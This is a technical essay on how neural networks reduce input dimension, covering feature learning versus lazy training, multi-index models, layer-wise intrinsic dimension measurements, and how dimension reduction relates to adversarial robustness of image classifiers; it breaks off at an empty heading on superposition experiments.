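Many studies report that trained networks reduce the dimension of their inputs without a built-in projection step. This seems to conflict with the theorems on frozen weights, in which training does not change the weights along hundreds of input directions. The conflict is partly verbal, because researchers use "dimension reduction" for three different properties.

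### Gradients, weights and hidden representations

One can test whether a network depends on only a few input directions by collecting the gradients of the learned function at many inputs and measuring the dimension of the space they span. If the gradients stay within a k-dimensional subspace everywhere, the function has the form g(Ux), where U is a matrix with k rows, and moving the input perpendicular to those rows does not change the output.

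A network may also have low-rank weights, which means that the rows of a large weight matrix are all linear combinations of a few vectors. If the first layer has low rank, the input gradients span only a few dimensions, because each gradient is a linear combination of that layer's rows. Low rank in a later layer doesn't guarantee this. For example, the output layer of a network with a single output always has rank 1, even if the output depends on many input directions.

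Or the hidden representation, the surface formed by a layer's activities, may have a low intrinsic dimension.

A network can have a one-dimensional hidden representation and still depend on a hundred input directions. Let the data coordinate x run from 0 to 2, let all 900 spare coordinates be zero in the data, and let

f(x, y) = Σ u_i · max(0, x + y_i − i/100), with i from 1 to 100 and u_i alternating between 1 and −1.

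On the data, every hidden activity depends only on x, so the hidden representations form a curve. But when x is between k/100 and (k+1)/100, the first k neurons are active, and the off-manifold part of the gradient has k nonzero entries and length √k. This length grows to 10 as x increases, while the slope along the data never exceeds 1. The gradients at different data points span 100 directions, and the first layer has rank 100.

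Having only a few gradient directions is not enough for robustness either. The linear function in the running example has rank-1 weights and the same gradient everywhere, but that gradient points mostly off the manifold.

### How neurons turn towards the informative directions

*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of how a network comes to neglect part of its input. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in all d directions, but the label depends on only a few of them. The data therefore vary in the label-irrelevant directions too.

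They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons on the hinge loss, which falls to zero on an example once the label times the output reaches 1. Before computing the loss, they subtracted the network's initial output and multiplied the result by a constant α. If α is large, tiny changes to many weights add up to a good fit, so the weights barely move, which is called lazy training. If α is small, the weights must grow to many times their initial size before the output reaches 1, which has the same effect as starting from very small weights. This gives the neurons time to change direction, which is called feature learning.

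Early in training no example is fitted yet, so the neurons do not influence one another. Each neuron's weights move along the average of label times input over the examples that activate it. In a simple case where the label is the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, and a neuron is active on all p examples, the average of label times x₁ is about 0.80. For an irrelevant direction the true average is zero, but chance correlation in the sample makes it about 1/√p. With 10,000 examples that is 0.01, so the weight on x₁ grows about 80 times faster than a typical irrelevant weight, compared with only 8 times faster with 100 examples.

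A neuron that is active on only some examples also has a systematic pull along its own irrelevant weights, but this pull becomes negligible as the neuron turns towards the informative directions. The chance correlations remain, so the ratio of informative to irrelevant weights rises at first and then levels off at a value proportional to √p.

Paccolat and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of a "stripe" task, where the label is negative if x₁ lies between −0.3 and about 1.19 and positive otherwise. In both 5 and 10 dimensions, the ratio followed √p early in training and at its maximum. It also followed √p in a three-dimensional task with a cylindrical boundary, where two directions are informative. The theory does not cover the last phase of training, when the network fits the few remaining examples, but that phase changed the ratio little in the simulations.

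Two details limit the effect. A neuron that no training example activates receives no gradient, so it keeps its random weights. Larger training sets also require a smaller α, because otherwise the network fits the data before the ratio reaches its maximum.

The ratio also compares root-mean-square weights per direction, so it doesn't account for the number of irrelevant directions. In the simplified calculation, 900 irrelevant weights of 0.01 form a vector of length 0.3, compared with 0.80 for the informative weight. Suppressing each irrelevant direction a hundredfold therefore protects the network less than that factor suggests.

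### What lazy training loses

In lazy training, the neurons keep their random directions, and the network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With randomly oriented neurons, this measure treats all input directions alike. The network can still learn a function that is flat in an irrelevant direction, but it needs examples from each part of the input space to do so.

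The test error falls roughly as p^(−β), where p is the number of training examples. Using scaling arguments, Paccolat and colleagues derive β = d/(3d − 2) for lazy training, regardless of how many directions are irrelevant. For feature learning, they derive β = (2d − 1)/(3d − 2) with one informative direction and β = (d + d⊥/2)/(3d − 2) with more than one, where d⊥ is the number of irrelevant directions. Their simulations agree with these values. The last two columns of the table convert the exponents into the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the error.

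| Task | Lazy β | Feature-learning β | Growth needed, lazy | Growth needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, d = 5 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Stripe, d = 10 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Cylinder, d = 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A further experiment supports the claim that suppressing irrelevant directions causes the improvement. Paccolat and colleagues shrank the irrelevant coordinates of the stripe data by the same factor as feature learning would have, then trained a lazy network on the rescaled data. It performed almost as well as a feature-learning network trained on the original data.

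A 16-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST also had a larger exponent with feature learning than with lazy training. The network's similarity measure became more informative about the labels during training, as it did for the stripe. This is indirect evidence, since nobody knows in advance which directions of MNIST are irrelevant.

Feature learning often does not help fully connected networks on images. Geiger and colleagues review experiments in which lazy training tended to give lower test error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks tended to do better with feature learning, with an exponent of about 1/2, compared with about 1/3 for lazy training.

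According to Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, shallow fully connected networks learn to ignore fixed linear directions, but they can do badly when the irrelevant changes are rotations or smooth deformations of the image. Shifting a handwritten 1 by a pixel changes different pixels from shifting a 7, so the first layer has no single direction to ignore. A network that adapts its weights anyway may overfit, and a kernel method can then work better.

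*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) adds that the amount of feature learning does not determine its form. Moving away from lazy training generally shrank both the radius and the dimension of each class's hidden representation. But from some initialisations, when feature learning was strong, the dimension shrank further but the radius shrank less.

### Rotation symmetry

Suppose a fully connected network is trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights, on inputs of 784 pixels that vary equally in all directions. A label that depends on only one pixel is then as hard to learn as a label that depends on an arbitrary mixture of all 784, even though the one-pixel problem looks easier.

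The reason is rotational symmetry. If we rotate every input and every first-layer weight vector by the same rotation R, every product w·x stays the same, and so do all the hidden activities, outputs and errors. Each training step adds a combination of inputs to w, so the rotated network receives a rotated copy of the original update, and the two networks make identical predictions throughout training. Gaussian starting weights with equal variances are just as likely after a rotation as before it, so the average accuracy is the same on the rotated and original data, even though the rotation has turned a single pixel into a mixture of all of them.

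The argument holds for networks of any depth, because only the first layer acts directly on the input. It also holds with weight decay, because rotating a weight vector does not change its length. It fails for convolutional layers, for penalties on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for optimisers such as Adam.

Identifying one pixel among 784 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of arbitrary directions that differ by at least some fixed angle grows exponentially with d, so identifying one of them takes a number of answers proportional to d. A two-class label provides at most one such answer. A learner with rotation symmetry treats all directions alike, so it needs on the order of d examples even when the label depends on a single pixel.

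Despite this, the network can still eventually find the relevant direction. The networks of Paccolat and colleagues start with the same symmetry, but the labelled data break it. In lazy training, the similarity measure stays symmetric throughout.

### How many examples it takes to find the directions

A multi-index model is a target that depends on the input only through k linear projections,

average label at x = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x),

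with k much smaller than d. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, describe feature learning in this setting as recovering the directions u₁, …, u_k in the first-layer weights. Most of the data and computation goes into this step. Once it is complete, the network only has to learn g, a problem whose size does not depend on d. (They then ask whether such a network is also robust, a question for the next section.)

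With one relevant direction u and Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the hard part of training is the start, because a random neuron w of length 1 has an overlap w·u of only about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d = 784. The strength of the gradient towards u depends on the shape of g. Any reasonable g is a sum of the Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another for a Gaussian z. The lowest non-constant degree in the sum is called the information exponent, s. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues report in their review of the field that s determines how hard single-direction targets are to learn for SGD that uses each example once and minimises squared error.

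A scaling argument gives the number of examples needed. When the overlap is m, the pull towards u is of order m^(s−1). The overlap starts at about 1/√d, so for s = 3 the pull starts at about 1/d. Each example also moves the neuron in a random direction, by about √d times the step size. To keep these random moves from erasing the overlap, the step size must be no larger than about m^(s−2)/d. For s of 3 or more, escaping from the small initial overlap takes about m^(−(s−2)) divided by the step size, which comes to about d^(s−1) examples at the largest allowed step size. The same reasoning gives about d examples for s = 1 and d log d for s = 2.

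| Target g(z) | Information exponent | Order of examples | At d = 784, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | d | 784 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | d log d | 5,200 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 615,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 480 million |

With far fewer examples the neurons stay close to their random directions, and the network may fit its training set without having found u.

When the target depends on several directions, the order in which the network can find them matters. The target z₁z₂z₃ gives no usable signal about any one direction until the neuron overlaps with the other two, so it is about as hard as a target with information exponent 3. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ contains the same product but is much easier, because the network can find the directions in sequence. The first term reveals u₁. Once the neurons respond to u₁, the second term pulls them towards u₂, and then the third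 reveals u₃. The leap exponent, which generalises the information exponent to several directions, measures the largest single step that training has to make in such a sequence.

Some of these failures come from the algorithm rather than the data. For example, y = z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but cubing the labels gives a problem of exponent 1, because the average of y³·z over a standard Gaussian is 324, which is not zero. Ordinary training can do something similar if it uses each example more than once. After one step, the network's output on an example depends on that example's label, so the next gradient contains products of the label with itself. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that reusing batches or changing the loss can overcome the single-pass limits in this way. The relevant measure is then the generative exponent, the lowest exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve.

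Transforming the label does not help in two-class problems, because if y is always 1 or −1, every function of y is a constant plus a multiple of y. A label such as the sign of z₁z₂z₃ therefore remains hard for gradient descent, although it depends on only three directions.

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Researchers model this with spiked distributions, in which one direction θ has variance 1 + κ and all others have variance 1. The initial pull now depends on the correlation between w·x and u·x. For d = 784 and κ = 100, this correlation rises from 0.036 to about 0.34 if the spike coincides with the relevant direction u, which makes the pull about 90 times stronger when s = 3. Larger inputs also produce larger gradients, which require a smaller step size and so offset part of this gain. If the spike is perpendicular to u, the correlation falls to 0.034, so the spike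 slightly weakens the pull.

Low-dimensional structure in the inputs therefore speeds up feature learning only when the high-variance directions are also the predictive ones. Low variance in a predictive direction is unfavourable, which agrees with the slow convergence Haldar and colleagues describe.

### Measured dimension from layer to layer

Most evidence about dimension reduction in practical networks concerns hidden representations. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the intrinsic dimension of these representations in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Their estimator, TwoNN, is a version of the neighbour-distance method used by Pope and colleagues, but it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours.

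The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer it ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with a lower final dimension tended to make fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94). The final representation is strongly curved. In VGG-16, it took about 200 principal components to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated the dimension at 18.

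Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two other estimators. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, repeated the measurement for ResNet-152 with 90,000 ImageNet images. The peak formed within the first 8 to 13 of 90 training epochs, and the rest of training mostly lowered the dimension of later layers. Within this network, the dimensions of individual classes in the output layer ranged from 13 to 29 but had almost no relation to how accurately the network classified them. The correlation that Ansuini and colleagues report thus holds across networks but not across classes within a network.

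The profile also depends on the task. In a large version of Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels, the dimension had two peaks with a minimum of about 24 between them, and the output had roughly the same dimension as the input. *Prune and distill* (2022) reports something similar in the visual cortex of rats, where the dimension rises from the primary area to an intermediate one and then falls.

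Measurements of untrained networks differ. The profile was nearly flat in the VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues tested, fell from 45 to 18 in Doimo's ResNet-152, and rose almost steadily in the ResNet of Recanatesi and colleagues. So it is unclear how much of the early rise is due to learning.

### Why the early rise cannot be a rise in dimension

A more basic problem with the early rise is that the true dimension can never increase from one layer to the next, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most some fixed factor L, so inputs within distance r of a point end up within Lr of its image. If the data have dimension m before the layer and m′ after it, the share of the data within a small distance r of a point scales like r^m before and r^(m′)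 after. The neighbourhood of radius Lr around the image must contain at least as much of the data as the original neighbourhood of radius r, however small r is, which is possible only if m′ ≤ m.

The estimated rise must therefore come from the estimators. They underestimate high dimensions, so researchers usually treat the values as lower bounds and compare layers with one another. Schulte and Rügamer point out that even this comparison fails, because the size of the bias varies between layers.

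An estimate of dimension based on neighbouring points can rise from one layer to the next even when the true dimension stays the same. Suppose a few thousand points are scattered over a rectangle of length 1 and width 0.00001. The true dimension is 2, but each point's neighbours lie almost exactly along the strip, so the estimate is close to 1. A layer that multiplies the width by 100,000 turns the strip into a square and raises the estimate to 2. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect and suggests that a network may undo such stretching in its early layers. On that study's synthetic hierarchical data, where the inputs have no dominant direction of this kind, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

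This fits a conjecture by Ansuini and colleagues, repeated in *Prune and distill*, that early layers remove differences in brightness and contrast. These differences dominate the distances between photographs, so removing them would let the estimator detect many weaker variations.

Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow the entropy of the variance, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. The pattern held in vision models and in three language models (Llama, Mistral and Pythia). The language models have 4,096 coordinates in every layer, so layer width cannot explain why their estimates rise. Variance probably spreads over more directions in the early layers, where the estimates rise, and concentrates again in the later layers, where they fall.

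The theorem is consistent with the later fall in estimated dimension but does not confirm it. A layer can concentrate 99% of the variance in 20 directions and still pass on everything else at low amplitude, which the next layer or an attacker can then amplify. A low estimate in the last hidden layer is good evidence that the network has organised its training images by class, but weak evidence that it has discarded any information.

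### Suppression requires variation

In the stripe task, all three kinds of dimension reduction occur together. The neurons align with x₁, so the first layer has one large component plus a small remainder, the gradients point mostly along x₁, and the hidden activities lie near a curve. This low hidden dimension shows that the network has become less sensitive to the other directions, because the inputs vary in those directions but the hidden activities barely change. In the 100-neuron example at the beginning of this section, the hidden activities also lie on a curve, but only because the inputs did, so their low dimension doesn't show reduced sensitivity.

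Linear regression shows why a model's treatment of directions in which the data don't vary can't be inferred from its treatment of irrelevant directions in which they do. In this example, the target has a weight of 1 on an informative coordinate. The input also has a label-irrelevant coordinate with variance 1 and a coordinate that is always zero, and there is enough data to make chance correlations negligible. The table shows the weights after training to t = 10, for two sizes of starting weight.

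| Coordinate | All weights start at 1 | All weights start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1 | 1 |
| Label-irrelevant | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 |
| Zero-variance | 1 | 0.001 |

In the first column, the network is as sensitive to the zero-variance coordinate as to the informative one. An experimenter who varied only the label-irrelevant coordinate would not detect this, and would conclude from either column that the network has learned to ignore irrelevant coordinates.

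As the second column shows, feature learning helps with zero-variance directions only by making the useful weights grow. The weights on the zero-variance directions stay small but do not shrink. In the experiments of Paccolat and colleagues with α = 10⁻⁶, the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had to grow about a millionfold, so each typically grew about a thousandfold. If the inputs had included blank coordinates, the weights on them would have ended up about a thousand times smaller than the informative weights. With 10,000 examples, the weights on label-irrelevant directions are larger than this, because chance correlations keep them at about a hundredth of the informative weights. The protection comes entirely from the weights starting small, and lazy training would provide none.

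Explanations based on SGD noise also depend on the inputs varying in every direction. Recanatesi and colleagues model this noise as random changes to the output weights and show that it acts like a penalty on the squared hidden activity, σ²Σ‖h‖², summed over the training examples. The penalty removes hidden activity that the output layer does not use. For linear networks, they derive a single best set of first-layer weights, but this solution is not unique if the inputs fail to vary in some direction, because the penalty does not act on frozen weights.

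The theorems on multi-index models also do not cover zero-variance directions, because their Gaussian inputs, with or without a spike, vary in every direction. They concern finding the relevant directions among many varying ones. Padding the inputs with blank pixels would not make the relevant directions harder to find, and a network that found them would keep its initial weights on the padding.

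## What learned dimension reduction does against adversarial attacks

A network that depends on only a few input directions gives an attacker fewer ways to change its output. This makes it more robust only if it discards the irrelevant directions instead of compressing them into the same few dimensions as the useful ones.

### The best case

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the relevant directions of a multi-index model can be all that a robust predictor needs. They measure the adversarial risk of a predictor f, which is the average over the data of

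max (f(x + δ) − y)², with the maximum over all δ of ℓ2 length at most ε.

The input has two parts: x∥, which lies in the k relevant directions, and x⊥, which is the rest. The theorem assumes that x⊥ is statistically independent of the pair (x∥, y). For any predictor f, averaging f over x⊥ with x∥ held fixed gives a predictor h that ignores x⊥ and whose adversarial risk is no higher than that of f.

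Since h depends only on x∥, the worst attack on h moves only x∥, and the attacker can choose it from x∥ and y alone. If the attacker uses the same attack on f, then by independence the output of f averaged over x⊥ equals the output of h at the shifted point. The average squared error of a varying quantity is at least as large as the squared error of its average, so under this attack the average squared error of f is at least as large as that of h. Allowing the attacker to change x⊥ as well can only increase the worst-case error of f.

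Zero-variance directions satisfy the assumption because a constant is independent of everything. A best predictor can therefore ignore them, but ordinary training may still leave the network's weights in those directions at their initial values.

The theorem suggests a two-stage method in which ordinary training of the first layer finds the relevant directions, and adversarial training then fits only the output weights. The number of examples and neurons needed for the second stage does not depend on the ambient dimension d. For Gaussian inputs and a polynomial target with one relevant direction, the full method needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible risk. With several relevant directions it needs about d², provided the target's average second derivatives give a clear signal about all of them. A non-robust learner would need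 nearly as many examples.

In simulations with 100 inputs, 100 neurons and attacks of length 1, adversarial training of all layers from a random start did considerably worse than starting the first layer from directions that ordinary training had found. Every step used new examples, so the gap cannot be due to a fixed training set that was too small. Adversarial training seems to be worse than ordinary training at finding directions, at least in this model.

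### Correlated directions and ℓ∞ attacks

Independence matters because averaging correlated inputs can make a predictor more robust. Suppose the label equals x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. A predictor that uses only x₁ has a gradient of length 1. Averaging the two coordinates gives the same predictions on the data, but the gradient has length 0.71, so an attacker needs a step 1.4 times as long to change the output by the same amount. With 900 identical coordinates, the average is 30 times as robust in the ℓ2 norm as a predictor that uses only one.

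Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues give a linear counterexample with correlated Gaussian inputs. If the label is u·x and the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the best weights under attack are

(Σ + cI)⁻¹Σu,

where c is positive and depends on the attack size. These weights point along u only if u is one of the principal directions of the data. For two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a label equal to x₁ and attacks of length 0.55, the best weights are about 0.73 and 0.23. They give an adversarial risk of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the best linear predictor that uses x₁ alone. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the theorem's assumption is unlikely to hold for raw images.

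The theorem also requires ℓ2 attacks. Let the inputs be independent with variance 1, and let u have one entry of 0.954 and 900 entries of 0.01. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 can shift u·x by about 1, as large as a typical label. The best linear function of u·x has an adversarial risk of 0.89. Setting the 900 small weights to zero lowers the risk to 0.14, although it removes information about the label. The best projection under ℓ∞ attacks can therefore leave out relevant directions.

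### Low-rank weights

The relevant input directions are not known for real networks, so researchers have looked at the rank of the weight matrices instead. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) uses a continuous version of rank called the effective rank. A matrix stretches its principal directions by factors called singular values, and the effective rank is the sum of these values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and √r for a matrix whose r nonzero singular values are equal.

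Adversarial training lowered the effective rank of the weights in a small fully connected network and made them sparser. Training without adversarial examples, but with penalties on the sum of the singular values and the sum of the absolute weights, improved robustness significantly. The penalty on singular values helped convolutional networks most, but adversarial training still produced more robust networks.

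However, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, cite two studies that link low-rank weights to greater vulnerability, because the remaining singular values become very large. The findings can be reconciled because rank is the number of directions a layer responds to, not the strength of its response. For example, if the squared singular values always add up to 1, going from 100 equal nonzero singular values to just one increases the most a matrix can stretch an input from a factor of 0.1 to a factor of 1. Langenberg and colleagues' penalty shrinks the singular values as well as reducing the number of nonzero ones, and the shrinking alone may explain the benefit.

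Which directions remain also matters. For a linear classifier with weights w and data in a subspace, removing the off-manifold part of w leaves every prediction on the data unchanged. The ℓ2 length of w cannot increase, but the sum of its absolute weights, which determines vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks, can. For example, suppose the data lie on the line through the origin and (0.8, 0.6), and w = (1, 0). Removing the off-manifold part gives (0.64, 0.48), which lowers the length from 1 to 0.8 but raises the absolute sum from 1 to 1.12. The new classifier is more robust to ℓ2 attacks and less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Langenberg and colleagues prove that ℓ∞ robustness does not fall as long as the projection does not spread the weights more evenly over the coordinates, a condition they consider mild.

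Directions that a layer almost discards may also matter for robustness. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) compared three vision-language models in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* and found that the model with the largest share of such directions degraded most under attack. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Attacks and natural corruptions

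Lower dimension can make networks more robust to attacks but less robust to ordinary image corruption. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, controlled how strongly individual neurons favour one class over the others. Training an 18-layer ResNet to have less selective neurons raised its average accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet pictures (such as blurred or noisy ones) from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. The same change made networks less robust to gradient-based attacks.

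The less selective networks also had higher-dimensional representations in their early layers. So networks with lower-dimensional representations were more robust to attacks but more vulnerable to corruption. But dimension was a by-product of the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show that dimension caused either effect. Selective networks may also give attacks less useful gradients, and only a gradient-free attack could rule this out.

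In a simple model, a classifier can have one of the two kinds of robustness without the other. One strong input equals the label, 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. Each of 900 weak inputs equals 0.1 times the label, plus independent noise with the same standard deviation. The table gives error rates for two classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean data | Extra random noise (standard deviation 1) | ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 |
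|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong input | 2.3% | 18.6% | 5.5% |
| Averages the 900 weak inputs | almost 0% | 0.4% | almost 100% |

Averaging cancels independent noise, but it doesn't cancel an attack that shifts all 900 inputs the same way. Each classifier's output varies along a single direction, so the difference between them is how many inputs that direction covers. A first layer that passes on 900 weak signals also has a much higher-dimensional representation than one that passes on a single strong signal.

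### Off-manifold robustness and readable gradients

In adversarially trained image classifiers, the input gradient often resembles parts of the object, such as its outline. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output changes less with steps off the data manifold than with steps along it.

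In the running example, only 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along the data. If the off-manifold part shrank from 3 to 0.1, that share would rise to 99%. The gradient, viewed as an image, would then look like a small change from one natural image to another.

A readable gradient is still weak evidence of robustness. It shows the direction of greatest sensitivity at an input, but not how far away the decision boundary is. The boundary may be close in a direction along the data, particularly if the classes differ in a low-variance predictive direction. It may also be close in a direction off the data, as with the function f = x − 100y² in the first section.

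### The inputs a network confidently accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study, for each class, the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9, rather than the network's gradient near the data. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, until the probability exceeds 0.9.

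They summarise the spread of the samples by the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. It equals d if all variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero.

| Network | Input coordinates | Participation ratio of the class regions | Participation ratio of natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
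| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, the region contains images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. Natural images typically reach about 0.3 for a simple caption. The region for a caption of random letters was as large as the region for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom".

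Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the correlation. The networks with the lowest participation ratios also had the longest paths from the starting noise to the class region. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and the participation ratios for those classes were only 80 to 140. At 43% robust accuracy, all the samples looked like noise.

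Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a high-dimensional class region fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it, and conclude that robustness requires lower-dimensional regions.

The geometric model replaces the region with an ellipsoid and calculates its squared distance from a random image. This falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, which is still a distance of about 7. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, the size used to test these networks, has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, which is too short to reach the ellipsoid. High dimension alone therefore does not produce adversarial examples in this model.

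### What the participation ratio measures

A region where the probability is above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. The probability changes continuously with the input, so every point in the region has a small ball around it that is also in the region. Measured values such as 250 describe how widely the samples spread, not the region's dimension.

That spread depends on the starting noise. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction. For standard networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the variances of the samples cluster tightly around 0.1. A short climb made these networks confident, so the samples kept most of their initial noise, which leads almost automatically to a participation ratio near 3,072. The method itself therefore partly produces the link between a short path and a high participation ratio.

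A low participation ratio is also ambiguous. Suppose the climb leaves the noise unchanged in 3,052 directions and adds a variance of 5 in each of the other 20. If we ignore the clipping of pixel values, the participation ratio is about 240, close to the value for the most robust networks, even though the samples still vary in every direction.

The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison between robust and standard networks, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly. A typical picture of a cat therefore lies outside a robust network's "cat" region but usually inside a standard network's. Part of the difference between the two kinds of network may reflect confidence. Setting a separate threshold for each network, for example at its median confidence on real images, would test this.

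### Ignoring and rejecting

Even an exact measure of the class region would not show whether a network ignores the off-manifold directions. A network that ignores them gives the same answer however far an input moves off the data, so its class region extends in all of those directions. A network with a thin class region instead loses confidence when an input moves off the data, which amounts to rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

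Three dimensions are enough to separate the two. The data coordinate x and two spare coordinates, y₁ and y₂, each run from −2 to 2. The training examples lie at x = 1 and x = −1, with both spare coordinates at zero. The predicted class is the sign of f, and the predicted probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which exceeds 0.9 when f is above 2.2.

| Classifier | f | Region with probability above 0.9 for class +1 | Shortest attack |
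|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores y₁ and y₂ | 5x | thick slab, x > 0.44, at every y₁ and y₂ | 1 |
| Sensitive to y₁ | 5(x + 3y₁) | tilted slab, unlimited in y₂ | 0.32 |
| Rejects inputs off the data | 5x·e^(−(y₁² + y₂²)/0.02) | thin tube, within 0.13 of the data line at x = 1 | 1 |

The ignoring and sensitive classifiers both have thick regions, but one is three times as robust as the other. The ignoring and rejecting classifiers give the same answer everywhere, so they have identical robust accuracy, although the ignoring classifier accepts a thick slab and the rejecting classifier accepts a thin tube. Robustness therefore does not require a thin class region.

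The same holds in high dimension. Suppose CIFAR-10 images varied in only 20 directions and a network perfectly ignored the other 3,052. The climb from random noise would leave those 3,052 coordinates unchanged, and the participation ratio would be about 3,050. By this measure, the ideal network would look almost exactly like the standard one with 0% robust accuracy.

The 2026 measurements support the claim that robust networks partly reject noise. Their samples lose variance in some directions, contain more of the broad patterns typical of photographs, and occasionally show a recognisable animal. A network that ignored everything except a few image directions would have left the noise in place. But the rejection is far from complete, since even in the most robust networks, the main directions of the samples match those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

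These measurements concern inputs far from any photograph. In the most robust networks, the path from noise to the class region had a length of about 24 (a squared length of about 600), which is 14 times the longest perturbation the attacks allow. Paths from photographs of other classes were only slightly shorter. The same network could ignore off-manifold steps of length 1.7 around a photograph and reject steps of length 20. To test for both, one could move real images off an estimated data surface and record the network's answer and confidence separately. Both stay constant as the step grows if the network ignores it, whereas confidence falls if the network rejects it.

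It is also uncertain whether a smaller class region causes robustness, since adversarial training may produce both. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to shrink the region. Training a network to reject noise, without adversarial examples, would test this better. I suspect its robust accuracy would improve little, because a network can lose confidence far from the data and still change its prediction near the data.

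### Packing many features into few dimensions

Besides dropping directions, a network can reduce dimension by packing many useful features into fewer dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in a hidden layer. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature slightly affects the readout of others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once.

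A small example shows how an attacker can use learned dimension reduction. The input gives the amount of evidence for each of four classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the four numbers into two dimensions by giving classes 1 and 3 opposite directions, and doing the same for classes 2 and 4. Its score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and its score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly chooses class 1.

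Changing the input to (0.675, 0.625, 0.125, 0.075) makes the scores for classes 1 and 2 equal, and any further step in that direction makes the network choose class 2, even though the evidence for class 1 is still the largest. The attack has length 0.05, and half of its squared length comes from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. Without the packing, an attack would need a length of 0.071, and the evidence for classes 1 and 2 would then be equal.

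The effect grows with the number of features. If n features have random directions in m dimensions, each of the other n − 1 adds about 1/m to the squared gradient of a feature's readout, so the gradient has length

√(1 + (n − 1)/m).

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the readout's combined sensitivity is 2.4, compared with 1 when every feature has its own dimension. A single other active feature typically disturbs the readout by only 1/√20, or 22%, of that feature's strength. As with the frozen weights, an attacker can choose a perturbation that combines many small sensitivities into a large one.

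### Experiments on superposition

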